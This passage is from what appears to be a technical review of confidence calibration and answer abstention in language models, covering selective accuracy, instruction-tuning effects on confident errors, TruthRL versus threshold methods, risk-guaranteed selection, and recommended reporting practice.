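The gap is also an imperfect measure of safety, because it penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one above it. A system that withholds every answer is useless but not unsafe, since the user sees no errors, yet the calculation assigns it the model's overall error rate. On MedicalQA, six of the seven signals for Gemma had a gap of 65.7 points. That is about what a system that never answers would get, since Gemma was wrong on 82.7% of these questions and the average target was about 17.5%.

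### Withholding up to 90% of the answers

Ties among the highest scores also limit how useful stated percentages are for abstention. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They withheld between 5% and 90% of the answers and measured accuracy on the rest. When they used stated confidence to choose which answers to withhold, accuracy stopped improving once they had withheld about half.

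This would happen if about half of the answers shared the highest percentage. The curve averages all 36 combinations, so the limit may be higher or lower for a particular model.

The paper's own method continued to raise accuracy over the whole range. It samples five answers to each training question and trains a classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether another sample would agree with the first. Training requires no answer key, and the trained classifier needs only one answer per question. Its average AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.635 for stated confidence and 0.655 for token probability. Measuring agreement directly with 100 samples gave 0.836, so predicting it from one answer loses much of the information. The method also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

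### Confident errors after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after instruction tuning. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. Two people checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493, so bad grading doesn't explain the increase.

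The researchers then looked for signals they could use to find the errors among the confident answers. On 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of two models, the best signal was the spread of the model's final probabilities over possible tokens. Its AUROC was 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Of Mistral's 5,537 confident answers, 74.6% were correct. Withholding the least certain 20% raised accuracy to only 77.7%. For Qwen, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%.

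A perfect signal would have raised Mistral's accuracy to 93.3% at the same coverage, so the actual gain was about a sixth of what was possible. Of the about 1,107 answers the system withheld, roughly 418 were wrong, compared with 281 for random withholding. By the earlier calculation, withholding these answers is worthwhile if an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an abstention.

Huang and colleagues explain the small gain by claiming that tuning pushes the model's confidence toward certainty uniformly across correct and wrong answers. Their own counts don't support this. The next table shows the share of correct and of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, before and after tuning.

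| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% → 45% | 0.9% → 10.5% | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 61% | 0.4% → 12.8% | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11% → 49% | 0.4% → 4.9% | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 13% → 45% | 0.6% → 4.8% | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% → 70% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 23.5% |

After tuning, a correct answer is still 4 to 10 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the threshold. Keeping only confident answers raises the tuned Mistral's accuracy from 41.6% to about 75%. Most of the benefit of abstention comes from that step, and the 3.1-point gain is in addition to it. A signal will usually look weak on answers that a similar signal has already selected.

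The same selection may also explain why the study found an AUROC of only 0.51 for semantic entropy on tuned models. Phillips and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.88 for three instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, but they tested all answers, not just the confident ones.

Tuning still does harm if the cut stays fixed at 0.95, because the error rate above it rises by a factor of three to ten. A stricter cut helps only a little. Keeping the best 70% of the tuned Mistral's confident answers, about 17% of all its answers, leaves an error rate of 21%, compared with 3.9% for the base model at 11% coverage.

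Parts of the study are inconsistent, so its exact figures should be treated with caution. Tuning made Mistral less accurate in the overall results but more accurate on both datasets in the breakdown. In that breakdown, 85% of the tuned model's correct answers and 14% of its wrong ones are confident, so the objection to "uniformly" holds whichever results are correct. The reported AURC for random rejection is 0.508, but it should equal the error rate, which is about 0.25. For agreement among samples, the study reports an AUROC of 0.535, but its reported 95% detection rate with 8.2% false alarms would require an AUROC of at least 0.87.

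### Training a model to abstain

Some developers instead train the model to say that it doesn't know. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The trained model usually makes fewer errors, but this could be because it abstains on questions it would have answered wrongly or because it answers more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage, k:

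error rate among kept answers = r₀/k − G − P(1 − k)/k

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G is the number of its errors that training corrected, minus the number of its correct answers that training made wrong, divided by the number of answers kept. P is the share of withheld questions that the original model had answered wrongly. When a threshold is applied to an unchanged model, G = 0. In the 500-answer example, r₀ is 0.08, k is 0.888 and P is 10/56, which gives the error rate of 6.8%.

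A comparison of TruthRL with thresholds on the original models covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. P averaged 59.5% with token probability, 84.6% with semantic entropy and 84.3% with TruthRL, so TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. Its advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1%.

P isn't comparable between models with different accuracy, because random withholding gives a P equal to the model's error rate. The original models made many errors, so a P of 84% was easier for them to reach than it would be for the 92%-accurate model in the example.

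The decomposition suggests training the model only to answer correctly and then applying an ordinary threshold. The error rates below are averages over the nine combinations, at TruthRL's coverage.

| Method | Error rate among kept answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy training, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, correctness probe | 26.0% |

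Accuracy training with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The comparisons covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built for reasoning. On the other two, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average. These results support the claim that a good threshold can match abstention training, but not that it is generally better.

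A threshold has a clear advantage for someone who needs a particular error rate, because it can be changed after training. Retraining with a different TruthRL reward for abstention changed coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations, and a lower reward did not always make the model answer more questions.

Training can also improve discrimination without improving accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* describes a method that rewards correct samples for agreeing with the others and wrong samples for disagreeing. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for a Llama model from 0.842 to 0.898 while accuracy stayed at about 67%. For a Qwen model, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.909 while accuracy fell by a point. The earlier finding is therefore specific to how TruthRL rewards abstention, and other training may improve the confidence signal itself.

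### Selection with guaranteed risk

A threshold that just meets the target on calibration data will often miss it on new questions. If 2 of 40 kept answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. Choosing the loosest threshold that seems to pass makes this worse, because it favours thresholds that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for both problems. *When should we trust the annotation?* applies it to the identification of molecules from mass spectra. It works as follows:

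1. Choose a target error rate r* and a small probability δ, such as 5%, that the guarantee may fail.
2. Collect graded answers that played no part in training the model or the signal, and sort them by confidence.
3. Test a threshold near the middle. If it passes the check in step 5, try a looser one, and if it fails, try a stricter one. Halving the range each time means that m answers require only about log₂ m tests.
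4. Divide δ equally among the tests, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.
5. For each threshold, count the n answers kept and the x errors among them. Find the error rate b at which x or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ divided by the number of tests. The threshold passes if b is below r*.
6. Use the passing threshold that keeps the most answers. If none passes, the data can't support the target.

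The value b in step 5 is an upper limit on the true error rate, and it solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of tests), with j running from 0 to x.

The keep-or-withdraw signal in the 500-answer example has only two thresholds that keep anything, so each gets half of a δ of 5%.

| Threshold | Answers kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 10.7% |
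| Withhold the withdrawn answers | 444 | 30 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

At a target error rate of 11%, the system keeps every answer and ignores the signal. At 10%, it withholds the 56 answers. At 7%, neither threshold passes, even though the observed error rate of 6.8% is within the target.

Strict targets require a lot of calibration data. With 1,000 calibration answers and ten tests, a 5% target requires at least 104 kept answers and a 1% target at least 528, even if none is wrong. With the 150 calibration answers that Phillips and colleagues used, a 5% target would require 99 kept answers without an error. Only one of their 12 combinations, Ministral on TriviaQA, had that many correct calibration answers in total, so even a perfect signal could not have provided this guarantee for the other 11.

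An accurate model can meet a guaranteed error rate even if its confidence signal is useless. Suppose a model is right on 980 of 1,000 calibration answers, its confidence values are random, and the target error rate is 5%. With ten tests, the upper limit on the error rate when every answer is kept is about 3.4%, so the model passes at full coverage. The guarantee is valid, but it comes from the model's accuracy and is not evidence that confidence can identify errors.

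If the target error rate is 1%, below the model's own error rate of 2%, random confidence scores have almost no chance of passing. At least the 528 top-ranked answers would all have to be correct, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 or less. A guarantee is therefore evidence for the confidence signal only if the target is lower than the error rate without abstention.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that the grades are correct. Correct answers scored as wrong make the limit too cautious, but wrong answers scored as correct can make it too low. The guarantee covers the average over all kept answers, so the error rate for a particular subject can still exceed the target.

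### What a report should include

A reader can't judge an abstention result from selective accuracy or AUROC alone. The table below lists a reasonable minimum set of items for judging one, filled in for the 500-answer example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 92% |
| Number of errors | 40 of 500 |
| Distribution of confidence | 444 answers kept, 56 withdrawn |
| Gain and coverage | 1.2 points at 88.8% coverage |
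| Gain from random withholding | 0 points on average |
| Largest possible gain at this coverage | 8 points |
| AUROC with 95% interval | 0.575 (0.52 to 0.65) |
| Coverage levels that a threshold can reach | 88.8% and 100% |
| Cut point | Withhold if the model withdraws, fixed before the test |

The gain needs both comparisons beside it, because the most a signal can gain depends on the model's accuracy and the coverage.

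Along with the error count, a paper should report how many of the errors someone checked by hand, since correct answers marked wrong can make up much of the total for an accurate model. It should also include a table of how many correct and how many wrong answers received each confidence value. Readers can then calculate AUROC with ties handled correctly, find every available threshold and choose their own weights for errors and abstentions.

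The threshold has to be chosen on one set of questions and tested on another, because the best threshold on the test set will look better than it is. If confidence is random in the 500-answer example, the 20 answers with the highest confidence are all correct about 18% of the time. Someone who searched for a good threshold on those answers could then report 100% accuracy at 4% coverage. The report should give the number of answers and errors in each set.
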